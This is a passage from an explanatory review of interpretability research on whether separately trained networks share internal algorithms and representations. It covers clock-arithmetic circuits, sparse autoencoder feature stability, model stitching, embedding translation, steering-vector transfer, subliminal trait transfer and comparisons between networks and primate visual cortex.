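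sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The points for 9 and 5 are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas turn them into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees.

The network then gives each possible answer, with angle z, a score of cos(x + y − z). The right answer scores 1, but on a twelve-hour clock the hours on either side of it score 0.87, and on a 113-hour clock they score 0.998. The network widens this gap by running several clocks at different speeds. At speed 5, each hour on a twelve-hour clock moves the point by 150 degrees instead of 30. If we add the scores from speeds 1 and 5, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds, and networks trained from other random seeds used the same method at other speeds.

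### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and found that some networks use a different one. The Clock requires multiplying a number from one input by a number from the other. A transformer can do this through attention, the part that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that the network could only add its two inputs before the next layer, the network still learned the task, using a method they called the Pizza.

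A Pizza network starts from the average of the two points. The pairs 9 and 5, 8 and 6, and 1 and 1 all add up to two o'clock. The average for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, half the sum of the two points' angles (420 degrees). The average for 8 and 6 also lies at 210 degrees, but the average for 1 and 1 lies directly opposite, at 30 degrees. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre of the circle, with opposite slices of the pizza giving the same answer, and the network has to identify which line the average is on.

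The method has a weak spot. The points for 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, and so is the average for 11 and 5, although one sum comes to two o'clock and the other to four. Zhong and colleagues used a clock with 59 hours, where no two points are exactly opposite. Points that are nearly opposite at one speed are usually not at another, so several speeds together can cover the gap. The weakness still affects the scores:

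Clock: cos(x + y − z)

Pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

A Pizza network's scores shrink when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, and a Clock network's do not. Zhong and colleagues used such differences to classify networks. Networks with ordinary attention mostly resembled the Clock, and those with fixed attention mostly resembled the Pizza. Some ran more than one method side by side, and small changes in settings or starting weights could change the method. If a Clock network and a Pizza network both answer every question correctly, we can predict their answers from the task alone, but we need to know which method each uses to predict how confident it is about a particular sum.

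### A family of solutions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis from clocks to other systems of moves, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. A matrix can represent each move, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for making one move after the other. For a clock the matrices are rotations, and each speed of rotation gives a different set. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks multiplied matrices in this way, but that the sets a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, depended on chance.

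A clock with 113 hours has 56 different speeds, so there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five. Two networks with five randomly chosen speeds each would share fewer than one on average. The task as a whole doesn't favor any speed, although the particular sums in the training set might. Because 113 is prime, we can turn any speed into any other by multiplying every number by a suitable constant (and taking away 113s as needed), and every correct sum stays correct.

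Researchers can disagree even about the method one network uses. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) also took apart networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five objects. Unlike Chughtai and colleagues, they concluded that the networks sorted the reorderings into families and worked with the families.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the methods networks use to add on a clock are all one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what the networks do to an old result about remainders. Suppose the sum is 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock. Dividing 9 by 3 and by 4 leaves remainders of 0 and 1, and dividing 5 by 3 and by 4 leaves 2 and 1. Adding these gives remainders of 2 and 2 for the sum, and two o'clock is the only hour with those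 remainders. A prime number of hours doesn't divide into exact groups like this, but the hours that land on the same part of the circle at a given speed form an approximate group. McCracken and colleagues argue that units respond to these groups, and that combining the speeds leaves one answer. Their theory predicts that in deeper networks the number of speeds grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and their experiments agreed.

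Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They grouped all the units that work at the same speed, studied the shape of each group's combined activations, and compared hundreds of these groups statistically. In their analysis, the shapes were equivalent in networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention.

### How much detail to ask for

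Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether trained networks shrink their scores for numbers that are far apart. The rest is about how much detail a description must include before two networks count as using the same algorithm. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the argument about representational convergence to tests of different strength, and the argument about clocks has a similar cause.

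| What is compared | Do networks trained separately agree? |
|---|---|
| Which unit does which job | No |
| Which speeds the network uses | No, the seed decides |
| How the network combines two points at one speed | Disputed. Zhong and colleagues say it depends on the attention, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say it is the same |
| Numbers as points on circles, with several speeds combined to pick the answer | Yes |

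Almost any correct methods of addition count as the same if we describe them loosely enough, but the description in the bottom row still excludes memorisation, which doesn't use circles. The network of Nanda and colleagues had memorised its sums early in training.

Similarity scores can be misleading for these networks. Suppose two networks both use the Clock algorithm to add hours on a twelve-hour clock, one at speed 1 and the other at speed 5. In the layer that stores the numbers, the first network places 12 next to 11 and 1, while the second places it next to 5 and 7. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score with two neighbours and their CKA are both 0, although their algorithms differ only in speed. A Clock network and a Pizza network that use the same speed place the numbers on identical circles, so they would score 1 on both measures in that layer. Two larger networks might therefore score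 low while sharing an algorithm, or high while using different ones.

### Neurons that recur in language models

Nobody can yet write down the whole algorithm of a large language model, so researchers compare parts, the simplest of which is a single neuron. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million words and pieces of words through the models and looked for pairs of neurons in different models that were active on the same ones. Depending on the model, only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had consistent counterparts. These neurons tended to have a clear function, such as responding to a certain word or position in the text.

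This share is small, but the models may have more in common than it suggests. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and two models could store the same concept in different combinations of neurons. All five models had the same size and training data, so the result doesn't show whether the share rises with capability.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to break a network's activations into simpler parts. It has two steps:

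features = the k largest entries of (E × activations + b), with the rest set to zero

reconstruction = D × features + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c until the reconstruction is close to the original activations. There are usually many more features than activations, but only a few features are active for any one input. Each feature has a direction, which is the list of activations it contributes, and researchers try to work out what the feature stands for from the inputs that activate it. An ideal SAE would have separate features for, say, cats and algebraic geometry. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary and the number of features its width.

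An SAE has its own random seed, so researchers can train two SAEs with different seeds on the activations of the same network and check how many features appear in both. They usually compare two features by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B model, shared only about 30 per cent of their features across seeds.

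The share depends on how researchers set up the SAE and the test. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses pairs of SAEs trained on text embeddings, the lists of activations that Google's Gemini embedding model uses to summarise a text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter test.

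| Source | Width | Cosine required | Features that reappear with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 0.7 | 92% |
| | 4,096 | 0.7 | 87% |
| | 32,768 | 0.7 | 54% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | 0.7 | about 75% on average |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 2,048 | 0.9 | 31% |
| | 16,384 | 0.9 | 20% |

The first three rows come from the same unchanged network, so the fall in the share of matching features, from 92 to 54 per cent, is due to the dictionaries. The fall is a little uncertain because the researchers used one extra seed at each width and allowed 64 active features instead of 32 in the widest SAEs. The number of matching features still rose with width, from 470 to 17,856.

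In the study with the stricter test, features from different seeds matched more often as SAE training went on. Two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order became less alike, with about 30 per cent of their features still matching at the end. When the researchers trained SAEs repeatedly on only 12,288 activations, almost no features matched between seeds.

### Why a dictionary varies when the network does not

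Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. In their main experiment, 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. Further training didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

They argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. For example, part of a network's activations might lie anywhere on a flat plane. One SAE could cover the plane with three features that point in the directions 0, 120 and 240 degrees, because we can reach any point on the plane by combining two of them in positive amounts. Another SAE could use 60, 180 and 300 degrees and do just as well. The closest features in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature in one would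 match any feature in the other, even though both SAEs describe the same plane.

The evidence fits this explanation. Unstable features from one seed occupied a smaller region of the activation space than stable ones, and that region was nearly the same in other seeds. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 100 known features and put 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this shows how instability can arise, not that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

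Unstable features also affect the network's predictions less. The researchers removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged its predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for how rarely those are active.

Stability depends partly on the network, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic methods could still give the features plausible descriptions, so a plausible description is not enough to show that a feature is real. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In a design that penalises large features instead of keeping a fixed number, 81 per cent of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the reconstructions were less accurate.

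*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a more hopeful account of the variation. It assumes that activations are sums of a few directions from a large fixed set, the "atomic" features. If enough combinations of these features occur, the efficient dictionary is provably unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. A small SAE should then find the most common atomic features, and a larger one should find those and more. In line with this, about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs of width 4,096 reappeared in every larger SAE, up to a width of 131,072.

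The two accounts disagree about what the remaining unstable features are. If they are rare atoms, larger and better SAEs should eventually find the same ones every time. If they are arbitrary choices of direction within a plane, they will keep varying between training runs however large the SAE is. The proof doesn't show which account is right, because it assumes that the atoms exist.

### Comparing dictionaries of two networks

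Finding that half the features match between SAEs trained on two networks doesn't show whether the networks differ, because two SAEs trained on the same network might match no better. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that learn to solve physics equations and found that different SAEs of the same network had little in common. Even when the researchers paired the features as well as possible, the average cosine between them was about 0.35. But a measure of how concentrated the causes of the network's behaviour are in a few features was stable when the researchers retrained the network from other seeds.

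Researchers also can't compare directions when two networks have different numbers of units, but they can compare which inputs activate each feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a concept as a set of examples, because in practice people interpret a feature from the examples that activate it, not from its direction.

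The work on atomic features used this approach to compare Gemini's text embeddings with those of Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. Each had an SAE with about 131,000 features. About 11,000 features (8 per cent) matched when the researchers required a correlation of 0.7 between their activations, and 27,000 (21 per cent) matched at 0.5. The matched features include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities, which two networks are unlikely to share by accident. To know whether 8 per cent is low, we would need the result of the same test on two SAEs of the same width, both trained on Gemini.

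The researchers suggest that networks may share a set of "platonic atoms", and that larger networks learn more of them. This would explain why capable networks become more alike. But their experiments varied the size of the SAE, not the size or capability of the network, so they have not tested whether larger networks learn more of these atoms.

A feature's direction is also distinct from its effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how close the directions of a matched pair of features are, and also checking whether removing each feature changes the output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this check rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

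### Circuits across sizes and families

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase. In *Towards Universality*, Junxuan Wang, Xuyang Ge and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with Mamba, a language model that uses a running memory of the text instead of attention. They found that most SAE features in one model had a similar feature in the other. The circuits that continue repeated phrases were also built in much the same way. One difference was that Mamba, unlike the transformer, wrote information about a word into its memory one position late.

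*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The components for each task appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. The attention heads that did a particular job sometimes changed during training, but the overall method stayed the same. This is evidence that the models share an algorithm at a coarse level, at least when they have the same design and training data. It doesn't show that the larger models were more alike than the smaller ones.

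Like dictionaries, circuits are not unique, because one network can contain several valid ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical rules, like the task with two lamps, and listed every explanation that passed their tests. They found several error-free circuits, several ways to interpret each circuit, and several algorithms that fitted each network. The number of explanations grew steeply with the size of the network. The 2026 paper reports that circuits are still not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. As its title suggests, though, the different circuits might all carry out one mechanism, which would make the lack of uniqueness less serious than the numbers imply.

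If larger networks allow more explanations, two researchers could study identical copies of a large network and publish different circuits for it. Differences between published circuits are therefore weak evidence that the networks differ. An increase in the number of valid explanations for a single network also doesn't show that larger networks vary more from one seed to the next.

### Splitting up the weights

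SAEs describe activations, which are the results of a computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits up the weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction in the activations and write another. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. Without this last condition, the method could invent a separate piece for every training example, which would fit perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works.

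They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, and the pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads. If one computation can be spread over several heads, the models in which Wang, Baker and colleagues counted different numbers of induction heads may still have worked the same way.

The pieces also split less often than features do. Of the roughly 4,000 features in a dictionary made by a method related to SAEs, 57 per cent had more than one match in a dictionary eight times as wide. When the researchers compared two versions of their own method, one with eight times as many pieces as the other, the figure was 2.7 per cent. But the pieces do not yet fully meet the third condition. A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces found some that changed the output moderately, and a search sixteen times as long found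 some that changed it drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues also ask whether a network has one true set of pieces at all. They suggest that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", in which case two runs of the method could find different pieces without either being wrong. A small matrix shows how this could happen. The matrix [1 0; 0 1], which leaves its input unchanged, is the sum of a piece that copies the direction (1, 0) and a piece that copies (0, 1). It is equally the sum of a piece that copies (0.6, 0.8) and one that copies (−0.8, 0.6):

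[0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64] + [0.64 −0.48; −0.48 0.36] = [1 0; 0 1]

If the inputs mostly lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split is better because each input needs only one piece. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, neither split is better. The weights are identical in both cases, so the uncertainty is about how to describe the network, not what it does.

Narrower decompositions may be easier to reproduce. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that looks only for the pieces a transformer needs for chosen prompts. Two runs with different seeds, both on the same two prompts about the programming tools numpy and pandas, found pieces that read very similar directions. Of the 77 pieces from the joint run, 69 also had a close match in at least one of the runs on a single prompt. Two prompts cover very little of what a language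 model does, so the pieces may be less consistent over its whole range.

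## Exchange tests: using one network's internals in another

Researchers can also move part of one network into another and check whether the combination still does its job. They then treat two sets of internals as equivalent if one can replace the other, instead of relying on a similarity score.

### Joining two networks

Plugging the early layers of one network straight into the late layers of another fails, because the units are in a different order in each. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tried it with image networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and the combined network got more than 99 per cent of photographs wrong. They then placed a stitching layer, a matrix S, between the two parts:

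answer = late layers of B (S × early layers of A (photograph))

Both parts stay fixed while S is trained on correctly labelled photographs. Network A, which supplies the early layers, is the sender, and network B is the receiver.

The receiving network was AlexNet, which on its own mislabels 43 per cent of ImageNet photographs. One sending network was also trained on ImageNet, another on photographs of places, and a third on a mixture of the two. The table gives the error of each stitched network.

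| Last layer taken from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Trained on both | Trained on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Second | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Third | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Fourth | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Fifth | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first two layers were interchangeable regardless of which photographs the network supplying them was trained on. The fifth layer was much less interchangeable, which suggests that early layers represent images in general while later ones depend more on the task.

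Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed the method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They measured

stitching penalty = error of the best stitched network − error of the receiver

and kept the stitching layer simple, so that it could not do the sender's work. In their image networks, it applies the same small matrix at every position in the picture. It can recombine units but can't compare one part of the picture with another. As a check, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

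Trained networks did much better. Networks that differed only in their random seed could replace each other's layers at any depth with at most about 3 percentage points more error. Another test paired a network trained on labelled photographs with one that had learned most of its layers without labels. Their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the added error never exceeded 3 points. CKA can be low even when the added error is small, because a stitching layer can discard anything the receiving network doesn't need. For example, adding a thousand units containing random numbers to a network would lower its CKA with other networks, but a stitching layer could ignore those units.

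Bansal and colleagues also varied capability without varying size. They trained networks of the same design on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 photographs and joined each network's early layers to the late layers of the 10,000-photograph network. Early layers trained on 25,000 photographs improved that network's performance. Layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the other way round. They concluded that better networks learn better versions of the same representations.

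### What the connecting layer can hide

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) dispute this reading of stitching in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They made pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so that a network could name the digit from either its shape or the background colour. They trained one network to rely on shape and another to rely on colour. The colour network's layers worked in the shape network at every depth, and the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

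Information about shape might still have passed through the colour network unused. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured squares and joined it to a network that had only learned grey digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer on the squares, treating each colour as a digit. The combined network scored 100 per cent at every depth, compared with the digit network's 99 per cent on real digits. Stitching also worked when they replaced the sender's activations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random lists of numbers, one list per digit.

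The two lamp networks from the discussion of harder tasks show how this can happen. Unlike network P, network Q distinguishes both lamps off from both lamps on, but its output is its first unit minus twice its second. A stitching layer can set Q's first unit to the sum of P's two units and Q's second unit to zero, and the answer is then always right. This works because Q's output depends only on that one difference, which P can supply without having the rest of Q's information.

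Suppose the stitching layer receives activations from the sender that form ten tight clusters, one for each category. If the layer has at least ten units, the proof by Kornblith and colleagues implies that some matrix can in general send the ten centres to any ten places, including places where the receiver gives the ten right answers. A stitching layer trained on labels can therefore act as a lookup table, as long as the sender has already sorted the inputs by category.

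Smith and colleagues also give tight clusters as the explanation, and two of their experiments support this. When they made the random clusters noisier, the stitched network's accuracy fell. They then stitched a digit network to itself with the labels moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and the stitching worked, particularly at later layers. Since the network can tell 7s from 8s, it must represent them differently.

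Stitching did not always work. Layers from a network trained on ten kinds of photograph worked in a network for recognising ten birds' songs only when joined just before the final step. The combined network then reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with the song network's own 78 per cent on songs. A network trained on photographs with altered textures reached at most 49 per cent when joined to an ordinary ImageNet network, whose own accuracy was 76 per cent. Smith and colleagues add that a failure is hard to interpret, because a good stitching layer might exist that training did not find.

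This weakens the evidence about capability. A better network usually separates its categories more cleanly, so its layers would make a better sender even if its internals were no more like the receiver's. The test with an untrained sender doesn't rule out this explanation, since an untrained network hasn't learned to separate categories. *Model Stitching* (2023) also reports a result that fits the explanation. A sender's late layers work well in place of a receiver's much earlier layers, although late layers should have lost detail that early ones still carry.

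Successful stitching is stronger evidence of shared information in early layers, because their activations don't yet separate the categories well. When two early layers are interchangeable, the sender probably does carry much of the information that the receiver uses. Similar geometry also helps stitching succeed. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a bound on the stitched network's error that depends on kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA. But successful stitching doesn't imply similar geometry, as the random clusters show.

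The stitching layer's training goal also matters. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), training the layer to give correct labels is too lenient, while training it to reproduce the receiver's own activations exactly is too strict, because some of those activations may not affect the output. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitched network to imitate the receiver's activations at each layer from the join to the next-to-last. It also attributes the misleading results to standard stitching's failure to test which changes to the input each network ignores. For example, a change of colour doesn't affect a network that sorts by shape but does affect one that sorts by colour.

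### Translating without examples

A stitching layer can act as a lookup table only if it is trained on inputs paired with their answers. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that trains without such pairs. It learns to translate between two models' text embeddings using a million embeddings from each, all of different texts.

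The translator is trained under several conditions. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back must return roughly the original. The translator must also preserve how similar each pair of embeddings is. For one pair of models, removing either of the last two conditions reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

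Jha and colleagues tested the result by translating a text's embedding and checking whether the closest of up to 8,192 genuine embeddings belonged to the same text. Five of the models were text models built on older language models: BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The first three rows of the table cover pairs of text models built on different older models. The last two rows involve CLIP, which also learned from images.

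| What they translated | Genuine embeddings to choose from | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of text used in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Text embeddings into CLIP's space | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| CLIP's embeddings of text into a text model's space | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is strong evidence of shared geometry among these text models. The random clusters could not pass this test, because ten random directions are all nearly at right angles to one another and their arrangement can't be used to match clusters to digits. The results on medical records are much weaker, though still far better than guessing. The two spaces might match less well on medical language, or the translator might not have learned that part of the space, since it trained only on questions and answers from Wikipedia.

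A simpler translator, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), does even better than vec2vec. It essentially rotates one model's embeddings onto the other's. It sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across the models so that the similarities among clusters in one model best match those in the other. It repeats this 30 times, uses the results to estimate roughly which texts correspond, fits a rotation to those estimates, and refines it. With about 26,000 embeddings from each model, it found the correct match 96 to 100 per cent of the time across the same 20 translation directions. It takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor.

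Since a rotation doesn't change distances, its success means the text models arrange texts in roughly the same way. The agreement is far from exact, with an average cosine between a translated embedding and the genuine one of between 0.49 and 0.71, or an angle of about 45 to 60 degrees. That is close enough to pick the right text out of 8,192, since unrelated embeddings are nearly at right angles. Picking from a larger collection would be harder, as Koepke and colleagues found when they enlarged theirs. Dar points out that these cosines understate the similarity, because the method first subtracts each model's average embedding, which makes up a large part of every embedding.

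Jha and colleagues' strong platonic representation hypothesis is narrower than the original in one way, because it covers only networks with the same training objective and modality. The models in the paper's main text also ranged only from 109 to 278 million weights, so the experiments don't show whether more capable models are easier to translate between.

### Moving a concept between language models

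Language models often represent a concept by a direction in their activations. Researchers can push a model's output towards the concept by adding a vector along that direction, called a steering vector, to the activations. If two models have similar internals, a steering vector from one should work in the other after a suitable translation.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred steering vectors between Llama 3 models. Each model has a list of numbers for every word it can output, and the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's lists to another's. They used this map to translate steering vectors from the models with 1 and 3 billion weights. The translated vectors mostly affected the 8-billion-weight model in similar ways to its own steering vectors. The method also worked between GPT-2 models of different sizes.

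Other experiments found less complete transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved steering vectors between Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights to change the language in which a model replies. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated steering vectors from a Gemma model into a Llama model, but the Llama model's own vectors worked better in most settings. These results fit the pattern that models share general organisation more than detail, although a poor translation would also weaken the vectors.

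Transfer also depends on whether a direction is used to change activations or to read them. Suppose each model has a single unit, and model B's activation is always twice model A's. Adding 3 to A's activation then corresponds to adding 6 to B's. But a probe, a simple program that reads information from activations, must multiply B's activation by 1.5 to get the same result as multiplying A's by 3. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore uses different rules to translate steering vectors and probes. It also cautions that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the second model, not that the two models have identical representations.

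### A trait that passes through numbers

Jha and colleagues also compared embeddings from different text models without translating them. Among three models built on BERT, one model's embedding of a text was nearly always closest to another's embedding of the same text. For models built on different language models, this matching worked no better than guessing. The three BERT-based models had inherited BERT's arrangement of units, and later training had not erased it.

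A language model can inherit a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and co-authors told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, both naming them as its favourite animal and showing the fondness in its writing. Cloud and co-authors called this effect subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, but generally not when the teacher and student started from different base models.

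A toy network with two weights, p and q, shows why the starting point could matter. For simplicity, the teacher acquires its trait by training instead of from a prompt. Suppose that

number output = p + q

cat output = 2p + q

Training the teacher to like cats raises p by 2 and q by 1, since p has twice as much effect on the cat output. The cat output rises by 5, and the number output rises by 3 as a side effect. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy the teacher's numbers. This raises p and q by 1.5 each, because they affect the number output equally. The student's cat output rises by 4.5, although its training included nothing about cats.

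A student from another base model might have the same number output but a cat output of q − 2p. Copying the numbers still raises both weights by 1.5, but the cat output falls by 1.5. In a real network, the other weights determine how p and q affect each output, and these weights differ between base models.

Subliminal learning is therefore evidence that capable models keep some internal details that differ from model to model. Two models may both continue lists of numbers well and discuss cats sensibly, yet link the two abilities differently inside. A different order of units can't explain why the trait fails to pass, because if the student were an exact copy of the teacher's base model with its units reordered, training would change it in the same way and the trait would pass. The failure is also compatible with the shared geometry of text embeddings, because models can arrange texts similarly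 while their weights connect unrelated outputs differently.

Schrodi and co-authors later found subliminal learning in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights too, but the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If that is right, the private detail may be visible only under some kinds of training. OpenAI does not disclose how it carries out further training, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the GPT results also depend on LoRA.

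## Comparisons between networks and brains

Nearly all the networks compared so far are built from layers of weighted sums and trained by small corrections to the weights. A brain is built very differently. Its cells send brief electrical pulses, and evolution and experience shaped its connections. Yet a monkey and a network can both recognise a chair in a photograph. If their internals were similar, the shared task would be a good candidate for the cause, as swimming is for the similar bodies of dolphins and tuna.

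Some of the similarity between networks and brains could come from design or data rather than the task. Engineers partly modelled convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small patterns, on the visual cortex. Networks trained on photographs also learn from scenes like the ones that eyes see.

### How researchers score a network against a brain

The usual method is to predict brain recordings from a network's activations. Researchers show the same pictures to both, and put the activations in a table X and the recordings in a table Y, with one row per picture in each. They then look for the matrix W that minimises

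squared error of (Y − XW) + λ × sum of the squared entries of W

where λ sets how strongly the method prefers small entries, which keeps W from fitting noise. They fit W on some of the pictures and use it to predict the recordings for the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual recordings is the score. W can ignore any activations it doesn't need, much as a stitching layer can, so a high score shows that the network carries information found in the recordings. It doesn't show that the two systems place pictures at the same distances from one another. RSA does compare the distances, and it needs no fitting.

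Noise limits both methods, because a brain's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. If half the variation in a recording is noise, even a perfect model can reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. Researchers estimate this limit, the noise ceiling, from repeated showings or by comparing several people, and often divide the model's score by it. In this example, a correlation of 0.50 would become 0.50/0.71, or about 0.71.

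An untrained network can predict brain recordings to some extent, because its random units still respond to brightness and edges. This makes chance performance hard to define, so a fair test of the effect of learning has to compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design.

### Object recognition and the visual cortex

The inferior temporal cortex, or IT, is the last in the series of brain areas that primates use to recognize objects. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared many biologically plausible layered networks. The better a network categorized objects, the better it predicted the responses of individual recording sites in IT. A network trained only to classify objects even matched the recordings better than one trained directly to predict them. These results encouraged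 the hope that better engineering would automatically produce better models of the brain.

That hope has weakened as networks have improved. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested how well 135 networks predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys. At higher levels of ImageNet accuracy, even the best-predicting networks predicted the recordings less well. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, though at many positions, and the recordings came from regions chosen for their response to faces. But the same decline appeared in three other sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for models of primate vision.

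Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that on one of these benchmarks, networks predicted the recordings better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, and worse beyond that. The best networks at that accuracy explained about half of the variation in the recordings. On another set of recordings, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy predicted responses in IT no better than a small 2019 network.

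The 2023 paper also used about 200,000 ImageNet pictures on which people had marked the parts they found important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks on ImageNet with an extra penalty for relying on other parts. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the ordinary ones, and they didn't show the trade-off between accuracy and predicting IT. Networks can therefore do the same recognition task well while relying on different features, and the task alone doesn't lead them to the features that monkeys use.

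### A plateau in more controlled experiments

The networks in these surveys differ in design, training data and training method all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying size and the number of training images separately. They scored them against recordings from four visual areas of monkeys, and against the objects that primates tend to confuse. On both scales, 1 is the best possible score. If C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations, the fitted curves are

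match with the brain = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

According to these curves, the match with the brain levels off at 0.48, less than half of the possible score, and a hundred times more computation closes about half of the remaining gap to that level. The match with behaviour keeps improving slowly towards 1, and the same increase in computation closes about a quarter of the remaining gap. Extra training images helped more than extra weights, and the match improved more for later visual areas than for early ones.

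One group of researchers found a plateau and the other a decline, but they may have measured different things. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the effects of network size and amount of training data. The decline might come from something that only the most accurate networks share, but Linsley and colleagues found that neither size nor architecture nor training data explained the differences among those networks.

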